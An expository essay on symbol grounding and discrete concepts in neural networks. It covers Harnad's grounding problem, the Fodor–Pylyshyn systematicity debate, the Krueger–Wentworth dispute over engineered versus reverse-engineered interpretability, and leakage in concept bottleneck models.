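# Symbol grounding and discrete concepts inside neural networks

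## What symbols are and what it takes to ground them

Symbol grounding is the problem of how a symbol, such as a word or a variable in a computer program, comes to stand for a particular thing or property in the world. Philosophers and cognitive scientists first raised it about programs that reason with hand-written symbols. It arises again with neural networks, which compute their answers by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, while the people who use them reason with separate, named concepts such as "horse", "striped" or "past tense". Anyone who wants to understand or control a network has to connect those numbers to those concepts. A designer can build the names in, so that the network's computation passes through labelled units, or attach names after the network has learned. Both approaches raise the questions of what counts as a symbol and what makes its label true, which researchers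 were debating long before today's networks existed.

### How a network holds a concept

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes a neural network as a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has a numerical activation, and its influence on another unit is that activation times the weight, or strength, of the connection between them. Input units encode the input, output units encode the answer, and the hidden units between them stand for neither. Training adjusts the weights until sample inputs produce the right outputs, but nobody specifies what the hidden units should compute.

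Modern networks arrange their units in layers. The activations of one layer, for one input or one position in a text, form the hidden state. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose internals researchers often study, the hidden state is a vector of 768 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to represent, whether or not anyone has a word for it. A concept is a feature that a person can name and recognise.

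The simplest way to store a concept is on a single unit, whose activation rises when the concept is present. More often the concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space, which assigns a fixed weight to each unit. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly the concept is present. With two units and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong reading, while the state (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The first unit alone would be misleading here, because its activation is higher in the state where the concept is absent. A designer can also force the network to choose from a finite list by replacing the hidden state with the nearest of, say, 512 stored vectors and passing only that vector to the later layers. Each entry in the list is discrete because the network either selects it or does not.

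In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. The individual units tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which move information between positions in a text, and found around 90 per cent of them polysemantic (cited in Boleda 2025, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*).

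A common explanation is superposition, the proposal that networks store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap. For example, two units can represent three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. When only one feature occurs, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the other two, so a network that ignores negative readings recovers the right feature. If all three occur at once, the arrows cancel and the state is zero. The scheme works well when features seldom occur together, but it leaves no unit with one clean meaning.

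Knowing which inputs activate a unit or a direction doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses it. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the internal value and observe how the output changes. Boleda's favourite example comes from a 2019 study of a translation model by Bau and colleagues. When they altered the activation of one unit while the model translated "the interested parties" into Spanish, "las partes interesadas" became "los partidos interesados". The article, noun and adjective all switched from feminine to masculine, and the result was still correct Spanish, though "partido" narrows the meaning to a political party. An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (2025), also includes a case in which changing one unit moved the French translation of "supported" from past to present tense.

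A negative result is harder to interpret, because a model can still produce the right output after losing a part it normally uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled some of the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence, the model could still partly do the task because backup heads took over.

### The regress of definitions

A symbol is a separate, reusable item that rules can combine and move regardless of its internal structure. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) gives a stricter definition, with eight conditions that apply to a whole system. The system contains arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules are themselves made of tokens. They combine and recombine tokens based only on the tokens' shape. Some tokens are atomic, and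 others are strings of atomic tokens. An observer can interpret the entire system, including its rules, as being about something.

Harnad's criteria are strict because almost anything can be interpreted as following rules. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but no part of it contains that rule, or any piece of the rule that could be reused in another. Harnad therefore requires a symbol system to contain its rules explicitly and to build them from parts that can be recombined.

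After defining symbol systems, Harnad asks where their meaning comes from. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with other characters, so looking those up only leads to more characters. This is very hard but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Code-breakers have deciphered dead scripts by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible to learn a *first* language this way, and adding all of Chinese literature would not help, since it is also only symbols.

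A program that only manipulates symbols is in the position of the first-language learner. Its users can interpret the symbols, but that meaning is "parasitic", in Harnad's word, on the meanings in the users' heads. Harnad took the point from John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching characters and produces answers a native speaker could have given, without understanding any of them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the problem to written language because words are symbols too, so text is ungrounded in the same way as logical formulas. This is one reason researchers now test how language models tie words to their referents.

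Defenders of symbolic models, including Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning from connecting the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answers that this leaves nearly all of the problem unexplained. Connecting a camera is easy, but the ability to tell horses from everything that might be mistaken for one is most of what a theory of cognition has to explain.

Harnad also limits the claim in a footnote, where he says that grounding is a problem for models of the mind. If a program performs well, its symbols need no meaning of their own, although Harnad suspects that a lack of grounding will show in a program's behavior. For example, a program that describes scenes may answer every question sensibly until an answer reveals that it lacks the information that a telephone still exists after the caller has left the room. This exemption does not cover labels inside a network. A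 person who reads the label "striped" on an internal unit relies on the label being true, and the network's final answer can be correct even when the label is false.

### Harnad's hybrid proposal

Harnad's account of how symbols are grounded starts from two human abilities. People can discriminate, which means judging whether two things differ and by how much, and they can identify, which means giving every member of a category the same name. For discrimination, Harnad proposes iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses. Comparing two copies is enough to tell two horses apart but not to recognize that both are horses, because there are endlessly many such copies and those of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys. Identification needs a detector that reduces the copy to the features that reliably distinguish members of the category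 from things they could be confused with. Harnad calls the detector's output a categorical representation, and the name "horse" attaches to that.

Once a few names are grounded in this way, combining them can ground others. If "horse" and "stripes" are each grounded in a detector, the string "zebra = horse & stripes" gives "zebra" a meaning without any zebra detector. A person who had never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise one.

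Harnad proposes using a neural network to learn the detectors. The network receives sensory copies with feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it sorts the examples correctly. It thus connects names to sensory input, while the symbol system combines the names. Harnad argues that this differs from an ordinary program with a camera attached because the detectors constrain how the system can use each symbol.

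The proposal resembles a modern network with labelled units, and it shares a weakness with one. Harnad writes that the learned features resolve the confusions "provisionally". For example, a network trained only on horses and ducks can name them all correctly by counting legs, but it will call the first cow a horse. Harnad's test requires the system to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, so it would expose this fault, but only if someone thought to include a cow.

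Later writers have raised more general objections. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks the same question about the vectors in language models, classes Harnad's solution as sensorimotor grounding and says that it fails for classical symbols and does not help with vectors either. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the whole problem ill-posed because it inherits from classical AI the picture of a ready-made symbol system that must then be attached to the world. This objection applies better to Harnad's question than to his answer, since the names in his hybrid system develop from learned categories and he explicitly rejects a free-standing symbolic level.

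### Systematic combination and graded meaning

Harnad left combination to the symbols because he accepted an argument that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had made two years earlier. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they argued against the connectionists that the mind cannot be a neural network at the level where thoughts represent things.

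Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rests on what they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A person who had learned English from a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, since each would be a separate entry. The natural explanation for why real speakers understand both is that the sentences are built from the same parts by the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn think thoughts are systematic in the same way, and they conclude that mental representations must also have parts and that mental processes must be sensitive to how those parts fit together.

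They compare two simple machines. One writes expressions on a tape and follows a single rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The rule works for any P and Q, however long, because the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A". The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The first node does not contain the second, so each such inference needs its own connection, and a network could have the connection from "A&B&C" to "A" but lack the one from "A&B" to "A".

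Suppose a thought is represented as a set of features rather than built from parts, so that the thought that John loves Mary is the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that this can become ambiguous when a second clause is added, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Adding more specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, can distinguish the two sentences, but then the number of basic features grows towards the number of sentences in the language.

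Their remark about labels bears even more directly on the naming of units. They write that in a network "the labels play no role at all" in how the machine operates. If every node is renamed, the network passes through the same states as before, whereas a symbolic machine behaves differently if the symbols on its tape are changed. They allow that a designer may have wired the network to match the labels, but then the labels influenced only how the machine was built. This is a fair description of the difference between a built-in label, a name tied to a unit during training so that training pushes the unit to match it, and a post-hoc label, which somebody attaches to the finished network without changing it. Neither kind of label affects how the finished network runs, but a built-in label could shape the unit during training, and how well it did so has to be measured.

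Connectionists answered that meaning comes in degrees, which hard symbols cannot capture. In Smolensky's account, a concept such as "cup" corresponds to many finer-grained "subsymbols", which are the activities of individual units and take part only in numerical computation. The connections between units act as soft constraints. Each favours or opposes a given outcome with some strength, and the network settles into the state that best satisfies them overall. The resulting behaviour may look as if it follows a rule, but the rule is only an approximation, and behaviour departs from it when the constraints conflict. Connectionists also liked that a network can still produce a reasonable output when an input fits no known pattern exactly, whereas a rule-based program may produce nothing.

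Fodor and Pylyshyn argue convincingly that graded behaviour does not prove graded representations. Several rules can be active at once, and continuous quantities can determine which of them applies, as was already common in the expert systems of the 1980s. They also conceded that a network can implement a symbolic machine, so systematic behaviour does not prove the absence of a network. Connectionists later looked for ways to give vectors real parts, such as tensor product representations, which bind each word to its role in the sentence. Current language models handle "the girl loves John" as readily as "John loves the girl", but researchers still disagree about how they do it and whether anything inside them combines in the way that Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

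Smolensky gave three good reasons for putting knowledge into explicit symbols: many people can share it, different people can check that a conclusion follows from it, and novices can apply it with little experience of the subject. People who want symbols inside a network today have much the same reasons.

### Boleda's synthesis

Boleda thinks the debate has lasted because language needs both discrete and graded representations. Some grammatical distinctions are all or nothing. For example, English verbs take a past tense and prepositions do not, and "a student are crossing the street" is wrong. But "a group of students are crossing the street" is acceptable, because the meaning of "group" affects the grammar. "Not" reverses a sentence, but "not unhappy" does not mean "happy". In "the frightened child", "frightened" may be a verb form or an adjective, and no rule settles which. Word meaning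 is vaguer still, and nobody can state when to say "fast" and when to say "swift". But it also has sharp distinctions, such as between the animal and the computer device called "mouse".

Boleda argues that a network can produce both graded and almost binary behaviour because it contains nonlinear functions. Boleda's example is the sigmoid, which turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Near zero the sigmoid is graded, and its output rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Far from zero it is almost binary. The output rises only from 0.993 to 0.998 as the input goes from 5 to 6, and it stays just as close to 0 for large negative inputs. Training can push a unit's inputs into either region, so the same unit can behave in either way, depending on the task.

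Boleda then turns from what networks could do to what trained models actually do, and counts as near-symbolic any small part of a network that is causally involved in handling a single linguistic construct. One example is the translation unit that controlled gender. Another is an attention head in the language model BERT that links possessives to their nouns. In "its giant Renton, Wash., plant", this head connects "its" sharply to "plant", across the words in between. Other heads in the same model spread their attention broadly, with no clear interpretation. Boleda concludes that large language models are near-discrete in some places, mostly in grammar, and fuzzy in others, and that this mixture develops because it helps them predict text.

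The evidence for the mixture is good but mainly limited to English grammar in fairly small models. Boleda admits that the definition of "near-symbolic" is fuzzy. A reviewer objected that nobody had yet shown that these local mechanisms work as symbolic components in a larger sense. Boleda grants that such research is scarce, but points to a few early signs of parts that a model reuses across tasks. Fodor and Pylyshyn would press the same objection harder, because a discrete switch for the past tense is not yet something that rules can combine with other things.

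Another reviewer complained that symbolic representations lose their appeal if people cannot interpret them. Boleda replies that a representation can be near-symbolic without being interpretable, and that since language is not wholly symbolic, nobody should expect to make language models transparent by reducing them to symbol systems.

### What a threshold gains and loses

Suppose a network scores a photograph of an animal from 0 to 1 on two features, giving 0.95 for "horse-shaped" and 0.55 for "striped". If any score above 0.5 counts as true, both features become true, and a rule that anything horse-shaped and striped is a zebra applies. Further rules about zebras can build on this result, and a person can check every step. But scores of 0.95 and 0.95 would have produced the same two values, so later steps can't distinguish an obvious zebra from a pony standing in the shadow of a fence.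 Small changes near the threshold can also change the outcome. If slightly different light lowers the "striped" score from 0.55 to 0.49, the rule no longer classifies the animal as a zebra.

Keeping the numbers has its own drawbacks. Multiplying the scores as if they were independent probabilities gives the conclusion "zebra" 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52, which preserves the doubt. Over a long argument, however, the doubts accumulate. Ten steps at 0.95 each leave a conclusion at about 0.60, whereas ten steps marked "true" leave it "true". If the individual doubts were real, 0.60 is more accurate and "true" overstates the certainty of the conclusion, but if they were only noise in the scores, the threshold has usefully removed it. Multiplying also assumes that a score *is* a probability, whereas 0.55 might mean that the network's evidence for stripes is inconclusive, or that there are certainly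 stripes but they are faint. A single number does not distinguish uncertainty from faintness, and the threshold discards both.

Whether discreteness is useful depends on the task, and it is only part of what people want when they ask for symbols in a network. Whether a unit is discrete, whether it has a name, and whether that name is correct are separate questions. Entry 37 in a list of 512 codes is discrete but may have no name. A unit trained to output a score for "striped" has a name but is not discrete. Cutting its score at 0.5 makes it discrete, but it may still respond to the dry grass behind the zebras in the training photographs rather than to stripes.

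Whether a unit's name is correct is the grounding problem for a single unit, and answering it takes two kinds of evidence. First, a unit named for stripes should respond to striped things and little else, even in pictures unlike those it learned from. A polysemantic unit can easily seem to pass this test if the person checking it happens to choose pictures that don't trigger its other responses. Second, intervening on the unit should change the network's output in the way that adding or removing stripes would. A unit can pass the first test and fail the second if it tracks stripes accurately but the rest of the network doesn't use it.

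## Should meanings be engineered in or discovered afterwards?

A designer who wants units with correct names can build a network whose units have chosen meanings from the start, or train an ordinary network and then work out what its units represent. David Krueger and John Wentworth argued about this choice in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum. Both work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Their exchange was short and informal, and Krueger spent about an hour on the post that started it. Later research bears on several of its claims.

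### Repairing a car or studying an elephant

Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, questioned alignment researchers' enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into mechanisms that a person can follow. In Krueger's analogy, a trained network is a healthy elephant, and a system that people design to be understandable is a broken-down car. For someone who needs a safe vehicle, repairing the car seems more sensible than studying the elephant until its behaviour becomes safe and predictable. For the car, Krueger had in mind neuro-symbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. Their design can enforce modularity, meaning that separate parts do separate jobs and exchange only specified information.

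The analogy rests on Krueger's argument that if people can build understandable AI with human-level general abilities, without losing much performance, then simple principles must underlie intelligent behaviour. Older work on AI has suggested some candidates, and Krueger asks why it should be easier to extract such principles from a network than to design with them. If there are no such principles, interpretability won't produce safe and competitive systems either. Krueger suspects that intelligence may be too complex for people to understand fully, since a concept such as fairness may have no precise central meaning.

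Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar point in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that much of a model's complexity deals with cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in those cases. This counts equally against a short explanation of a network and a short list of rules written by a designer, because both would miss those cases.

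Several people replied to Krueger that recognising a good mechanism may be easier than inventing one. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested in the comments that a network could consist of understandable pieces that people could never have chosen and assembled themselves. Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that nobody knew how to build by hand a system that could do many of the things the language model GPT-3 could do, but admitted that nobody had yet reverse-engineered an algorithm from a large network that would have been harder to write by hand. Krueger replied to Nanda that somebody still has to extract the pieces from the network, and that it isn't clear this is easier than assembling them.

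Both sides compared networks to computer programs. Koen Holtman, agreeing with Krueger, likened a trained network to a program by an amateur who knows nothing about the subject and keeps adjusting the code until it passes every test. Holtman wrote that software engineers who need provable safety build a program to be understandable from the start, rather than trying to prove that code like the amateur's is safe. Chris Olah (2022), in an essay for the Transformer Circuits Thread, was more hopeful. A compiled operating system is also an enormous file of numbers, and people can often work out eventually what such files do. Olah expects networks to be at least as hard. They could be much harder, because programmers had already divided the operating system's source code into parts, and nobody did that for a network.

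Krueger's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)* describes the choice as one between engineering, where researchers start with systems they understand and try to make them more capable, and reverse engineering, where they start with capable systems and try to understand them. Krueger thinks competitiveness favours reverse engineering and safety favours engineering, and that researchers can pursue both.

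### A name does not fix a meaning

Wentworth replied that nobody has a car. The apparent car is more like the one in *The Flintstones*, which moves only because the people inside are running. On this view, symbolic systems look understandable because people supply the understanding, and researchers study the elephant to learn the principles they would need to build an engine.

The reply relied on a post from earlier that year, Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). The post considers a small causal model of the kind associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The model seems easy to understand, but the calculation never uses the words "rain" and "sprinkler". The same diagram and arithmetic could describe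 how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Wentworth calls such words "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after a programming language that early AI researchers used for symbolic reasoning.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same point about networks but exempted symbolic machines. Wentworth's argument covers those too. A symbolic machine reacts to the shape of its tokens, but renaming a token everywhere in the data and the rules doesn't change what the machine does.

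Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, for example by finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. The equivalent test for a causal model is to delete the names of its nodes and work out from the rest of the model what each one stands for. Wentworth thinks this is as hard as interpreting a neural network, because a node called "tree" might not represent trees, and checking it takes the same work as checking an unnamed neuron. The name can also lead people to assume they already know what the node means.

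The renaming argument shows that a node's name alone doesn't determine what the node means. It's less convincing as evidence that the two kinds of system are equally hard to interpret, because a working model has more than names and arrows. If a rain gauge sets the value of the "rain" node, the gauge ties the node to rain, and anyone can inspect the gauge. One commenter similarly argued that engineers ground the symbols when they define how concepts map to the system's inputs.

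Wentworth answered that variables in human-written programs also come to differ from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. For example, a colleague may store milliseconds in a variable that a programmer named "timeout_seconds", making the program wait a thousand times too long. So names can be inaccurate even when people write the whole program. But a programmer can find the mistake by searching for every line that sets the variable, while training leaves no such line to find. Wentworth conceded that the problem is much more severe in automatically generated systems than in hand-written ones of the same size. He added that a fair comparison must use automatic generation on both sides, since hand-written logical models cannot do what deep learning does.

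Wentworth's argument is also stronger for large learned systems than for the small diagrams that illustrate it. A later review of his post agrees with the argument but calls the title too strong. A probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can understand neither.

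### Connecting a network to symbols

Krueger objected that much of this missed the point. A lot of interpretability research is about how a network uses its concepts in a larger algorithm, which is a separate matter from what the concepts refer to. For example, someone can recognise a sorting procedure in a program without knowing what it sorts. Neuro-symbolic designs are also attractive partly because they can enforce properties such as modularity.

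Wentworth partly agreed. He favoured using networks to ground symbols and then building understandable logic on top, but he argued that the symbols will only mean what people intend if designers find the right structures inside the network to "hook them up to". Training the network to output certain symbols for certain inputs isn't enough, because a network can score well on a training objective without doing what its designers wanted.

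A driving system might use a neural network to output the symbol "red light" or "no red light", with a hand-written rule that brakes the car whenever the output is "red light". If the designers train the network only on whether the car brakes at the right moments, it will learn to output "red light" for a child in the road as well. The car still brakes correctly, but the symbol now means "reason to brake". The error shows only when someone reuses the symbol, for instance to alert the city to traffic lights stuck on red. Researchers have proved that a network can learn to satisfy a rule perfectly while its symbols have the wrong meanings.

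A modular design can make it much easier to discover that a symbol has the wrong meaning, even though it does not supply the meaning. Wentworth's conclusion that modularity has limited value if nobody knows what the symbols passing between modules mean therefore seems too pessimistic. In the driving system, the network passes a single two-valued report to the rule, so a tester knows exactly what to check and can show the network some scenes with children and no traffic lights. In an ordinary network, the same information might be spread over thousands of numbers in several layers.

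### Good grounding and confidence in it

Krueger said that he and Wentworth now agreed on a good deal, but he still disputed Wentworth's claim that interpretability is a *necessary* step towards robustly grounded symbols. He replied that the claim is false if "interpretability" means reverse engineering as researchers now practise it, and empty if it just means having well-grounded symbols. Interpretability could also mean understanding the grounding well enough to be justified in trusting it, but that isn't necessary either, because a symbol can have the right meaning without anyone being able to know that it does.

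The last point is correct, but it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to rely on the symbol. Krueger accepts that justified confidence is much better, and proposes getting it from theory, experiments, or either combined with interpretability. A theory would have to specify which ways of training a system produce the intended meanings. Krueger doesn't offer one, and doubts that any of these methods will give as much confidence as people would like.

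Experiments can provide a good deal of confidence, within limits. If a tree detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen photographs, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on photographs from the same source is below about 0.1 per cent. This result does not cover photographs from other sources. If the detector actually responds to green texture and the source contains no green walls, more photographs from that source will never expose the fault, but examining what the detector computes might. Wentworth therefore has a good case that looking inside helps, even if Krueger is right that it isn't strictly required.

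Krueger also doubted that symbol grounding was the right framing, because he saw no clear boundary between symbols and non-symbols. He admitted that he struggled to say why this mattered. Boleda's examples of language models that are near-discrete in some places and fuzzy in others support the doubt. But Wentworth's argument doesn't need the boundary, since a unit named "tree" can track trees or fail to, whether its output is binary or graded. The doubt may be a bigger problem for Krueger's own preferred designs, in which somebody has to decide where the network stops and the rules begin.

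### What later research adds

The best recent evidence that engineering can make networks easier to understand comes from models with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models while forcing most of the weights to zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need, leaving the circuit that performs it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text about equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, which is not true of dense models.

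These results support Krueger's claim that designers can build in a clearer structure. They don't show that designers can build in meanings, because nobody specified what any unit in the sparse models should stand for, and researchers had to work that out afterwards. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability, although Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both. Critics estimate that sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as standard training. One of the researchers thinks that estimate is pessimistic because the team had not tried hard to make the method efficient, but still doesn't expect it to become as efficient as standard training.

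Reverse engineering also has problems. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many tools for explaining a finished network approximate its computation, so an explanation can fit the approximation but be false of the network. A more basic problem lies in how researchers show that a network carries out a given algorithm. They look for a map that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables. Then they take the value of a variable from one input, insert it while the network processes another input, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

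*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can pass this test perfectly on any network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, such maps scored almost perfectly even on untrained networks with random weights, including on a task that required picking the right name to complete a sentence. In those cases the map must have done the computation that researchers would have credited to the network. One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which read a variable off directions in the hidden state, but this is justified only if there is reason to think the network stores its features that way.

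The result also weakens the argument that reverse engineering is easier because people need only recognise a good mechanism. When maps are unrestricted, people can't reliably recognise a correct interpretation. Krueger had noted in the follow-up post that the argument assumes they can, and had compared it to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

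*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats the two approaches as complementary. Most deployed systems are still dense networks, so people will need to explain finished networks for some time, and what they find can guide better designs. Gao and colleagues already combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between the models' hidden states.

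### Evidence that would favour each side

If building in meanings works, a labelled model should perform about as well as an unlabelled one trained with similar data and computation. Its units should also pass both tests of a correct name, on unfamiliar inputs and under intervention. High accuracy on the final task is weak evidence, as the driving example shows. Krueger's case also requires checking to take less work than it does in an ordinary network. If every built-in label takes as much investigation as an unnamed neuron, then Wentworth is right that the label has saved no work. Steerling-8B, a language model trained with labelled concepts, is large enough for a useful test of this.

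Meanings found afterwards should pass the same tests, using a simple map that fails on an untrained network. They should also reappear when researchers retrain the network from a different random start, and account for most of the behaviour they are meant to explain. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, so the unexplained part could include something important. How much that matters depends on what the explanation is for. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that researchers can get some signal about whether a model is lying without understanding how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger thought they probably do need to understand such things. A partial explanation would support Greenblatt's view if it reliably caught lies in new situations, and Krueger's if it worked only on the examples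 used to find it.

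## Concept bottleneck models: labels trained into a layer

A concept bottleneck model is the most direct way to build names into a network. One layer has a unit for each named concept. Training pushes each unit to match its concept, and the layers after it receive only those units' outputs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea from older systems that recognised faces and animals by their attributes. Ordinary networks had overtaken those systems in accuracy.

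### From image to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input such as a photograph of a bird and outputs a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". The second, f, takes only those scores and outputs an answer, such as the species. To convert an ordinary network, designers resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and add a second loss (a measure of error that training reduces). The task loss measures how wrong the final answer is, and the concept loss measures how far each unit's score is from a person's label for that concept. Every training photograph therefore needs concept labels as well as a species label, but the trained model can classify a new photograph without either.

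Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the same labels, so f never encounters g's mistakes until the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g actually produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the names count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units need not match anything. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

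### Birds and knees

The original experiments used two image collections. One had 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes. On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, it misidentified 19.9 per cent of the photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network and 24.0 per cent for the independently trained model.

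The named units got about 3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong. When Koh and colleagues used linear maps to read the same concepts from an ordinary network that was already trained, the error was 9 per cent. This supports building named concepts into the network, at least when people know beforehand which concepts they want. The bottleneck models were also more accurate on unfamiliar backgrounds. When each species appeared against one kind of scenery in training and another in testing, the joint model's error was 48.2 per cent and the ordinary network's was 62.7 per cent.

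The original bird annotations were noisy, however, so the researchers replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow received that label. A unit could therefore match its "black wing" labels by recognising crows from their beaks, without detecting wing colour.

The main attraction of the design is that a person can correct it while it runs. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that score, and f then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by copying in the dataset's labels. Correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, while the bird models improved greatly only after several groups of corrections. Independently trained models benefited most, since f had learned from true labels. But an X-ray model trained jointly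 with a λ of only 0.01, whose scores supported good predictions without matching the named concepts very well, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts.

### What a score can carry besides its name

Suppose that species A and species B both have black wings, and that no other concept on the list separates them. The "black wing" unit gives 0.90 for photographs of A and 0.93 for photographs of B. A person would read both scores as "yes". But f can multiply the score by 100 and subtract 91.5, which gives −1.5 for A and +1.5 for B. The sigmoid function turns these into probabilities of 18 and 82 per cent that the bird is a B. The unit has passed on a difference between the species that its name does not describe, which researchers call leakage.

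Joint training rewards giving the two species different scores. For a concept whose label is "yes", the usual concept loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score, which is 0.105 at 0.90 and 0.073 at 0.93. Holding A's score down to 0.90 therefore adds about 0.03 to this loss. If f gave each species a probability of 50 per cent, the task loss would be 0.69, but giving the right one 82 per cent reduces it to 0.20. With the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the weighted concept loss rises by 0.0003 while the task loss falls by 0.49.

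Suppose a person looks at a photograph of A, confirms that the wing is black, and sets the score to 1. The second part then computes 100 − 91.5 = 8.5 and identifies the bird as a B with near certainty, which is wrong even though the wing is black. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) describes a version with two concepts, in which the model scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the other way round for dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, but the second part can tell them apart by comparing the scores.

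*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a quantity:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c stands for the yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ for the graded scores. If A and B are equally common, knowing that the wing is black leaves one bit of uncertainty between them, which a score of 0.90 removes, so the unit leaks one bit.

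A unit can leak even if it classifies every example correctly. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a relation between a symbol and the set of examples it applies to. The "black wing" unit can meet this definition perfectly, because a threshold at 0.5 selects exactly the right birds. But changing the unit's value doesn't affect the answer as a change in the wing should.

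### Experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the X-ray model with only one concept at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The joint model, which had to estimate the concept from the image, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so its single unit must have carried information about the grade that the concept lacks. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected each bird concept and found that the "wing pattern" units depended on the whole bird. They cautioned that such maps may be unsuited to these models, but one would expect this result when labels are assigned by species.

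Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, and found that the concept units in sequentially trained models behaved much more like the true concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak too. They trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the images. Both concepts were then always false, so the accuracy should have been 50 per cent. It was 69 per cent, even though the concept units had finished training before the odd-or-even task began. A unit's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and that distance carries information about the image even when the digit is not a four. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that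 leakage can also mislead people about the world, since a high score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease in a model even if tremors and the disease were not strongly correlated in the data.

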